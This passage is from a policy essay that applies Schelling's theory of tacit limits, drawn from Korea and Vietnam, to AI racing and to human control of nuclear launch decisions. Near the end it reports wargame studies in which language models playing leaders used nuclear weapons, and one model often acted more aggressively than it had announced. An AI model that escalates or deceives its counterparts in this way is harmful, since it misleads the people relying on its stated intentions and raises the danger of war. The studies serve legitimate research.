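Carson concedes in an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), that this kind of cooperation may lead governments to intervene more often, because intervening is less risky when they expect the enemy to keep quiet. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, adds that satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators now make secret wars much harder to hide.

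### Telling a bargain from self-restraint

The most serious objection to using Korea as evidence for Schelling is that each side may have held back regardless of what the other did. The United States may have spared Manchuria because it feared the Soviet Union, and China may have spared Pusan because it had few good bombers.

Self-restraint and a bargain leave the same targets untouched, but only a bargain depends on the enemy's conduct. A government that is only restraining itself will go on sparing a target until its own reasons change, while one that is keeping a bargain will stop if the enemy breaks the terms, and has a reason to let the enemy know this in advance. Schelling described reprisals in the same way, as acts that a government had withheld and could have gone on withholding if the other side had kept to the bargain.

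So evidence of a bargain would be an order or warning that makes restraint conditional, or a breach that the other side answers by dropping one of its own restraints. It must also be clear that the government could have attacked the target and saw some advantage in doing so.

American restraint in Manchuria meets much of this standard, because Washington could have bombed the airfields but spared them on a condition. It falls short because Washington explained that condition more clearly to its allies than to Beijing.

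Zhou's decision to cancel the raid on Kimpo is some evidence of a bargain. A message from him saying that China would lose its airfields in Manchuria if it bombed Seoul would be nearly conclusive. Without one, he could have cancelled the raid because he was cautious about the armistice talks or about losing three bombers.

The summer of 1952 offers a rough test. The Americans dropped one of their restraints by bombing the Sui-ho power plant on the Yalu, and Kim asked his allies to drop one of theirs in response. They refused, which would be surprising if the two sides had been trading one restraint for another. But the bargain may have been narrower, with American restraint in Manchuria exchanged for communist restraint in South Korea. The Americans had kept to those terms, since the bombs fell on the Korean side, and this reading is consistent with Zhang's account. However, the reason Stalin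 gave Zhou concerned volunteers and state planes, and he doesn't mention the Manchurian airfields in either record.

There is even less sign of a bargain over Japan. Moscow did not hit an American base in return for the mistaken attack on its Siberian airfield. None of the Soviet documents discussed here makes Japan's safety depend on how the Americans treated Manchuria. Fear of a world war is enough to explain why Stalin left Japan alone, and it would have been enough even if the Americans had bombed the airfields in Manchuria.

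Both governments had to keep the secret about the pilots. American silence would have been useless if Moscow had boasted about them, as would their Chinese uniforms if Washington had published its intercepts. But this was hardly an exchange, because Truman had good reason to keep quiet whatever Stalin did in return. The situation was closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma, since neither side had much to gain from breaking the silence. Washington could have scored a propaganda victory, but doing so would have created public pressure for a war it did not want.

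The CIA's forecast of March 1951 is also evidence for Schelling. American analysts inferred an unannounced limit from what Soviet pilots were doing and expected Moscow to keep to it. They were broadly right, which shows that one side could recognize the other's restraint from its actions, but not that the Soviet Union was offering that restraint in return for something.

Korea therefore provides good evidence of conditional restraint on one side and some evidence of it on the other, but fear or weakness explains several cases just as well. Some of the limits were probably part of a bargain, though a looser one than Schelling's list suggests.

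### Bombing North Vietnam to send a message

A decade later the United States tried to use force to tell an enemy what terms it would accept. In August 1964, after reports of two North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, President Johnson ordered air strikes and announced that "we seek no wider war". Schelling admired how the response fitted the offence. He added that the most important audience was the enemy, whose judgement of the strikes would decide what happened next.

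But the second of those attacks, on 4 August, almost certainly never happened. American sailors had misread their instruments on a dark night. Washington thought it was sending a measured reply to two attacks, while Hanoi knew it had made only one. An act of force can serve as a message only if both sides agree on what it is responding to.

The sustained bombing of North Vietnam lasted from March 1965 until late 1968. Its planners increased the pressure in steps so that Hanoi would always have more to lose by continuing, but Hanoi kept sending men and supplies south.

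Schelling called this use of force "compellence", which means making an opponent do something rather than deterring it from acting. His definition, which Anne-Marie Slaughter quotes in her introduction to his book, requires an action that stops or becomes harmless only if the opponent responds. He also thought compellence needs a deadline: "We move, and you must get out of the way. By when?"

The bombing of North Vietnam did not meet these conditions well. Hanoi would have had to give up a war it considered vital, and Washington could not easily have checked whether Hanoi had stopped supplying the fighters in the South. Gradual pressure also gave the North time to move its stores, build up its air defences and get used to the raids.

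This failure counts against the idea that a government can convey complicated terms by adjusting the amount of pain it inflicts. Bombing can be increased or reduced, but the enemy cannot tell from one raid what it would have to do to prevent the next. The failure counts less against the theory of limits, because recognising where a rival will stop is much easier than persuading it to give up what it is fighting for. The United States did not invade North Vietnam or use nuclear weapons, and China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to the North but kept its infantry out of the war. Memories of 1950 and fear of a wider war probably contributed more to this restraint than the bombing did.

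The journalist Fred Kaplan holds Schelling partly responsible. In an article excerpted by History News Network as *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he writes that Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's concept while looking for ways to pressure the North in early 1964. Schelling's books support part of this charge, because an official who wanted to bomb gradually could find a justification in them. Schelling advised governments to hold their power to hurt in reserve and wrote that diplomacy might require a measured pace.

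Kaplan's full article also complicates the charge. He describes how John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's who worked for McNamara, asked Schelling what the United States should demand that Hanoi stop doing. It had to be something that the North could stop, that Washington could see it had stopped, and that it could not simply resume once the bombing ended. The two men talked for more than an hour and could not think of anything. Schelling also advised that if the bombing did not work within the first few weeks, it never would.

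Schelling was more approving in print. *Arms and Influence* came out in 1966, in the second year of the bombing, and treats the campaign as an interesting new kind of warfare. Schelling noted that the circumstances were unusual because North Vietnam could not bomb the United States in return, but he did not mention that he had been unable to say what the United States should use the bombing to demand. Most of the responsibility belongs to Johnson and McNamara, who chose to bomb and to continue for three more years, but Schelling shares some of it because he helped make the policy look more carefully reasoned than it was.

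## When rivals in AI could keep an unwritten limit

Some limits in Korea lasted the whole war and others less than a day. Six questions, based on Schelling's theory and the Korean record, help in judging whether an unwritten limit on AI could last.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Is it a limit of kind? | Schelling thought rivals who can't negotiate would find "no gas" easier to settle on than "a little gas". |
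| Is it the only obvious stopping place? | His parachutists could meet at the only house on the map, but those who chose among many crossroads all picked different ones. |
| Would the other side see a breach? | Each side in Korea could usually tell whether bombs had fallen on Manchuria or Pusan. |
| Can the disadvantaged side live with it? | The players who preferred tails did better by accepting heads, but some held out and got nothing. |
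| Do governments control those who could cross it? | MacArthur moved his own line for ground troops, but he had to ask Washington before bombing China. |
| Could the two sides restore it after a breach? | The border limit survived the mistaken attack on a Siberian airfield, while Schelling feared that one atomic bomb would discredit non-use for good. |

The Yalu does fairly well on all six questions, although some American pilots secretly crossed it. The rule against bombing within five miles of the river didn't separate one kind of action from another, and five miles wasn't an obvious place to stop. Washington dropped the rule within hours. The six answers can't be added up into a score, because one bad answer can be enough to make a limit fail.

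### Why an obvious limit still needs a shared interest

The 38th parallel was an obvious limit too, but Washington thought it had more to gain by crossing it. A focal point helps rivals choose among outcomes that both can accept, but it can't give them a reason to want any of them. If a government prefers an unrestricted AI race to every available limit, making one of those limits clearer won't persuade it to accept one.

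Repeated dealings can create a shared interest even when each side is tempted to cheat. Suppose two governments are keeping a limit on AI. One that secretly breaks it gains 3 per round until the other notices. The other then abandons the limit too, and the cheat loses 1 per round forever. Each government cares less about the future than the present, so it multiplies gains and losses in the next round by 0.8, those in the round after by 0.64, and so on.

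If the rival notices after one round, the cheat gains 3. The later losses are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., which adds up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so the cheat ends up worse off. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 3 + 2.4 = 5.4. The losses then start a round later and are worth only 0.64/0.2 = 3.2, so the cheat ends up better off.

| Weight on the next round | Rounds before the rival notices | Gain from cheating | Later losses | Does cheating pay? |
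|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | No |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5.4 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5.7 | 8.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 3 | 8.1 | 7.3 | Yes |

A more patient government can be trusted for longer, but in this example halving its impatience buys only one extra round.

The same reasoning can support a strict limit, a loose one or several in between. Game theorists have proved that if players are patient enough, almost any outcome that both prefer to the punishment can be an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to break the limit in every round. So the governments still need a focal point to settle on the same limit.

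All this assumes that the rival will still be able to punish a breach. A breach in AI might give the cheat a decisive lead, one so large that the rival can no longer punish it. If the chance of this is q, the expected losses in the first row of the table fall from 4 to 4(1 − q). Once q is above a quarter, the cheat can expect to gain more than it loses even if the rival notices after one round, without counting whatever the cheat can do with its lead. Bombing Manchuria could not have given the United States such a lead, because the Soviet Union would still have been able to retaliate.

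Experts disagree about whether AI could ever give a state this kind of lead. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its retaliation, because the state could never test such an attack realistically and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons.

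If Fearon is right, a trailing state could still deter an invasion. But a nuclear threat is a poor response to a smaller breach, such as an oversized training run, so his argument leaves much of the problem unsolved. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may still attack to prevent it.

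### Why models of the AI race disagree

Recent models differ on whether self-interest could lead a state to hold back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) think it could. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant area. Racing improves a state's chance of building it first, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would ruin both states. A state that pauses can still win, and its AI would then be safe.

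The result depends mainly on how the harm from a loss of control compares with the benefit of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the loser gets nothing and both states have a fairly good idea of what building superintelligence takes. It shows how many times larger than the benefit the harm must be before a state prefers to pause.

| State | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
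|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its follower | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The 73% is the leader's chance when both states make the same choice. If the two states are equal, both race when the value is below 1.6, and no focal point would help. Above 8.9, both pause without one. In between, each state wants to do what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on their expectations. The follower needs much more persuading to pause than the leader does, because a race is its best chance of catching up.

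Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This shows growing concern, but the model requires both rival governments to be worried enough, and American polls provide little evidence of how worried the Chinese government is.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gets a similar result from a simpler game. Two countries choose at the same time whether to speed up by neglecting safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, they tend to speed up. If the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had earlier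 called this a trust dilemma, arguing that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race for it to risk a great-power war.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even a huge shared danger will not deter the racers. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and costs 10 to deploy. It has a 50% chance of being safe, and otherwise both sides lose 100. Deploying first is then worth 50 − 50 − 10 = −10 on average. Waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −50, because the side that waits faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize. Doubling the loss from the disaster makes both figures 50 worse, so deploying first is still 40 better.

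This argument depends on the rival deploying if you don't. Tan assumes it will because he is modelling the last stage of a race. If the rival might also hold back, and we count that outcome as zero, the same numbers can lead to a different conclusion.

| | Rival will deploy if you wait | Rival will hold back if you do |
|---|---|---|
| **You deploy first** | −10 | −10 |
| **You wait** | −50 | 0 |

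A government that expects its rival to hold back should now wait, so the race is a trust dilemma again. This suggests that the two camps disagree less about the danger than about whether restraint can be mutual. Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's race in the same way, because a state that does not launch a first strike can usually expect to survive.

In Tan's model, though, fear of disaster can lead governments to race rather than hold back. If each government thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 40% chance, the payoff from waiting falls to −60. The worse the disaster would be, the more a government with these beliefs wants to build AI first, and both governments may think this way about each other.

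Repetition doesn't help in every model either. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, AI-designed "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries.

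*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium, but always racing no longer is. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and both firms would be better off keeping pace. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing, but that difference is enough to make it race.

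Several of these models have a middle range in which expectations matter, and Schelling's theory is most useful there. Nobody knows whether Washington and Beijing are in that range, because the models' results depend on guesses about the size of the prize and the danger.

### How a leading state could show restraint

A state that is pulling ahead may want to reassure its rivals, if only so that they don't attack it first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise is narrower than an agreement not to race.

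A signal of good intentions works only if a government with bad intentions would not send it. Spending money on reassurance fails this test because an aggressive government would also be willing to pay. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war while it builds up its lead.

A public promise is better in principle, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But a state with a decisive lead may no longer need other countries' trust, and its own voters may not punish it for deceiving an enemy. A new president might also have different aims. Truman's public assurance in November 1950 did not stop the Chinese offensive.

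Patell and Guest therefore look for ways to make breaking a promise impossible, or harmful to the country that made it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The risk of losing the chips would give the United States some reason to keep its promise, though an aggressive United States might take them back by force, and it is hard to say how many chips would be enough. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack would be more reassuring, but such designs are speculative, as are AI systems that would always refuse to help with aggression.

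Less drastic steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, giving Congress more control over first strikes, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. None of these would reassure a government that was sure it would soon face an unbeatable and hostile United States. But a real government would probably be less sure. It might doubt that a decisive lead was possible, or expect one to be temporary, so modest reassurance could be enough to stop it from starting a war.

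Sharing the benefits could also help by making each side less afraid of coming second. If the winner in the earlier example gave away half the prize, deploying first would be worth −35 and waiting −25, so each side would rather wait. Tan recommends prize-sharing for this reason. Like the other promises, though, a promise to share is weak because the winner would have to keep it after winning.

### What rivals can see

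A government can learn something about a rival's AI programme from a distance. A data centre that can train leading models is large and needs a lot of power and cooling, so satellites can photograph its construction, and its electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it could run. But these clues don't show what the chips are doing. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that serving customers, making models more capable and doing safety research all use the same chips.

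Spies and hackers may find out more, but a government can't rely on having a source in the right place. It may also be reluctant to use what it learns, as Washington was with its intercepts of Soviet pilots in Korea. A government that discovered a breach of the limit through stolen files might have to expose its source to explain why it was retaliating.

Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to check that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't do what the limit forbids, and that there are no systems it doesn't know about. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require inspectors to look into both military and commercial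 secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. This would create a limit based on the kind of AI used, where none exists now. The distinction between atomic and conventional weapons, which governments and campaigners also had to build, is a partial precedent. But a state planning to cheat would have a strong reason to run its military AI on civilian hardware.

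AI companies also have systems that they have not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races in secret keeps whatever lead it builds before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if the rival detects the racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to speed up detection.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looks at firms that can stop permanently but can't restart. If each learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster, because if one stopped first, the other wouldn't respond in time. Faster detection usually helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. So when the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat better monitoring can make an early halt harder to sustain, while much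 better monitoring makes it easier again.

The time available for a response may also shrink while both sides are keeping the limit. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, with computing power doubling every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of honest restraint, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more computing power, even though the gap between their AI systems would look exactly the same.

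With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to make it no better than cooperating. But monitoring costs more as the time to respond shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start.

These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it is unfavorable to unwritten limits. The governments in Gan's model have agreed to pay for monitoring, whereas governments with only a tacit understanding would have to depend on their own intelligence services. Near-equals would have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

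### The companies in between

American generals and pilots sometimes stretched or broke the limits in Korea, but they were under orders. Private companies do much of the leading AI work, and they have rivals of their own. Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and another among a handful of companies. Most models of the first race assume that governments decide how fast to go, and Abraham and colleagues say so explicitly.

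Companies may be as trapped in a race as governments are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI would leave them worse off on average. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both speed and danger. A government trying to keep a limit would then have more companies to watch, each in more of a hurry.

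Some company leaders say they would welcome restraint if it were mutual. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September Amodei publicly called for slowing frontier AI development, and the heads of several other American companies supported him. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front, though a limit that suits those companies may also reduce the danger.

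A rival government may not care whether a company acted alone. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If an American company crossed a limit without its government's permission, Beijing might well conclude that Washington had approved it.

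An unwritten understanding between governments gives companies no rule to follow, so each government would have to turn its side of the limit into a law, a licence condition or an order. The rival could also learn from that rule where the line was, much as it could from the parachutist's remark about the highest hill. If a company broke the rule, its government could punish it openly, just as Washington openly relieved an air commander after the attack in Siberia. But the company would still have the more capable model, and the rival would want to know what had happened to that model.

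## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands

Governments run their own nuclear forces, so a limit on AI in nuclear command would depend less on private companies than a limit on training AI models would. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping have already stated such a limit. When they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, they agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

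### What governments have promised

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Separately, it says they stressed prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made the statement about nuclear weapons before.

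Beijing published two accounts. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but nothing about the risks of AI systems or about military AI. Less than four hours later, a spokesperson posted *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists both missing points as common understandings. Each government could therefore see that the other had published nearly the same promise. In October 1950, by contrast, Zhou Enlai's warning reached Washington through an ambassador whom American officials distrusted.

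GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months before the meeting. The two governments could apparently agree on one sentence even though they could not agree to negotiate. But that short sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it doesn't mention AI or define control.

The American nuclear posture review of 2022 made a broader promise to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made a similar promise. In December 2024 Congress stated in the annual defence act, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, and a president can rewrite a posture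 review without asking Congress.

In the most recent US–China exchange, according to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi promised to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise would apply to far more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer and may require less human control, because an officer who clicks "confirm" is involved in a decision without necessarily controlling it.

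### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes the Lima statement and the British and French promise. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

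The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the nine states that voted against it, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, identifies the nuclear-armed states that abstained.

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
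|---|---|
| For | None |
| Against | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

None of the four governments whose promises the resolution quotes voted for it. They may have objected to its scope, since it covers whole systems rather than the single decision in the Lima sentence. The American delegation said it voted against a wider resolution on military AI because that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The delegation's explanation is only a hint about why it opposed the nuclear resolution.

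UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records Russia's reasons. The Russian delegate called the resolution premature and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss such a sensitive subject. He added that governments had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so they could interpret any promise differently. The point about definitions may have been an excuse, but it is a fair objection, for the reason Myerson gave about disputed boundaries.

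A government could abstain or vote against and still want humans to make the decision. India abstained, then told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*).

### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command has several stages, and computers already do some of the work in most of them.

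| Stage | What happens | Existing automation | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and warning | Satellites and radars look for missile launches | Computers turn signals into alerts | Finding launches, or preparations for them, in more data |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an alert is real | Software combines reports from several sensors | Estimating the odds of a false alarm |
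| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and present options | Planning software helps to prepare options | Ranking options and predicting the enemy's reply |
| Authorisation | The leader decides | None in normal practice | Making the decision |
| Transmission | Crews receive and check a coded order | Networks route messages | Routing orders around damage and spotting intruders |
| Delivery | Crews launch, and the weapon travels to its target | Missiles guide themselves | Steering nuclear-armed drones that can change course |

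NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, thinks command systems and autonomous nuclear weapons are the two most likely nuclear uses of AI in the near to medium term. Within command systems, it singles out early warning and reliable communication, neither of which requires a machine to choose whether to fight.

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision, with a system known as the Dead Hand, which SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm, covers in its history of Cold War automation. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, it could pass on the power to launch. By most accounts this power went to a few officers in a deep bunker, who still had to give the order. The designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not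 build it.

### Which of the possible limits is a limit of kind

"No AI anywhere in nuclear command" is a less simple limit than "no gas", because automation and basic AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, as Rautenbach (2022) points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*. The governments would have to decide which software to remove without an agreed definition of AI. They could ban only deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) describes deep learning as a much larger challenge than the older techniques. Engineers would understand that distinction, but two rival leaders would be unlikely to each arrive at it without discussing it.

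A complete ban could also rule out software that would make an accidental war less likely by recognising false alarms better than people do. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) stresses that many of the risks and benefits come from the same features of the technology. A system that analyses a warning faster gives a leader more time to think, unless the government then demands a faster decision.

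A rule of "no AI in advice" allows AI in warning systems but bars its use in advising a leader what to do. However, it is unclear where advice begins. A general might write his whole briefing himself after reading an intelligence summary produced by a language model, and a model's estimate of a 97% chance that an attack is real is more or less advice already.

"A human decides" comes closest to a limit of kind. Either a person gives the order or a machine does, and a president can understand the difference without technical help. The limit also suits leaders, who are unlikely to want to give this power away. But it doesn't specify how much the person has to know, how much time they have to think, or whether they could realistically refuse, which are all matters of degree.

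The British and French promise is meant to address this by including the actions that inform a decision. This covers more of the danger, but the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and somebody has to decide which actions are critical.

### When the human approves whatever the machine recommends

People who work with a reliable automated system tend to trust it too much, a habit known as automation bias. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter for enemy missiles. In both cases, the human crew had seconds to decide and chose to fire, and three airmen on their own side died.

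Some invented numbers show why this matters for nuclear warning. In this example, an attack is under way on one day in 100,000. The warning software never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it gives one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. An officer reviews the alarms. He catches 90% of false alarms when he checks them properly, and simply approves the rest.

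| How often the officer checks | False alarms that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every time | 10 |
| Half the time | 55 |
| One time in five | 82 |
| Never | 100 |

In every row a human decides, so a government could move from the first row to the last without breaking its promise.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If false alarms became ten times rarer, they would come about once every 27 years, and an officer could spend a whole career without seeing one. He might well stop checking, and then all 10 false alarms would get through, which is no improvement on the worse software with a careful officer.

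The best-known example of a person rejecting an automated warning of nuclear attack happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

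But Petrov's job was to assess alarms, and someone else would have decided whether to retaliate. A government could replace him with software and still say truthfully that a human decides, because a leader would still make the final decision. That leader would get the alarm later, with less time to respond and probably with a high confidence score attached. The Lima sentence therefore does not protect the human check that worked in 1983, though the British and French wording arguably does.

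### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have had language models play leaders in invented crises to study how current AI would handle such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The models led two nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

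On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and it told only that model about the change.

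Each model played 14 sides in all, because a game against a copy counts twice. The table converts Payne's percentages into numbers of sides.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

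Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both times GPT-5.2 reached it, the accident rule had turned an already extreme choice into the most extreme one. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained when the game had no deadline. Of the six sides it played without a deadline, one used nuclear weapons, compared with all eight of the sides it played with one. Payne warns that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

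The tactical strikes are notable because Schelling thought a limit on nuclear war was most likely to hold at the first nuclear weapon, and the models didn't stop there. Claude had its own limit, just short of all-out war, but its rivals could hardly have relied on it. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

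Earlier experiments had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which five models ran countries through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. All of them were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In another, which Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models more aggressive and easily swayed by how the researchers described the situation. The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) considers whether cultural associations in a model's training text could make it more restrained in one language than in another.

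These results are weak evidence of how a real command system would behave. The models played leaders, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have given a model that role. They had a written scenario instead of radar data, military procedures and colleagues, and they knew only what the prompt told them about their country. The rules awarded an unfinished game to whichever side was ahead, so neither side could settle for a stalemate as the governments in Korea did. Only models played in Payne's tournament, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Developers have since replaced all three models.

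The experiments are more relevant to advice. A leader who asked such a model for options might get a well-argued list that included no concessions, and might not notice the omission. The leader's choice from that list would still count as a human decision.

### What a rival could check

The table applies the six questions for an unwritten AI limit to each of the three candidates.

| Question | No AI anywhere | No AI in advice | A human decides |
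|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a limit of kind? | Only if both sides agree what AI is | No | Yes, for the final order |
| Is it the only obvious stopping place? | No | No | Nearly |
| Would the other side see a breach? | No | No | Probably not |
| Can the disadvantaged side live with it? | Doubtful if AI improves warning | Perhaps | Probably |
| Do governments control those who could cross it? | Mostly | Only partly, as staff may use AI informally | Yes |
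| Could the two sides restore it after a breach? | Hard to confirm | Hard to confirm | Only if the breach did not cause a launch |

All three do badly on the third question. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether a person or a program would send the launch order. Inspectors would have to look inside the systems that each government guards most closely, and an engineer could change the software after they left. The Dead Hand did not become public knowledge until the early 1990s, years after it entered service. In the repeated game described earlier, a player could gain by cheating if its rival took even two rounds to notice.

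But that result also depended on a gain from cheating, and a secret machine that retaliates automatically gives its owner little, because it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. A government that automated retaliation to frighten its rivals would want to tell them, so it might disclose this kind of breach itself. North Korea did something like this in 2022, when it passed a law under which an attack endangering its nuclear command would "automatically and immediately" bring a nuclear strike. The law may only refer to standing orders for officers, and it does not mention AI.

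Governments can also have motives other than deterrence for automating their nuclear forces. Moscow kept the Dead Hand secret, perhaps because it reassured Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch at the first warning. A government that automated its forces to fire faster would also have good reason to hide it.

### Whether any government wanted to cross the line

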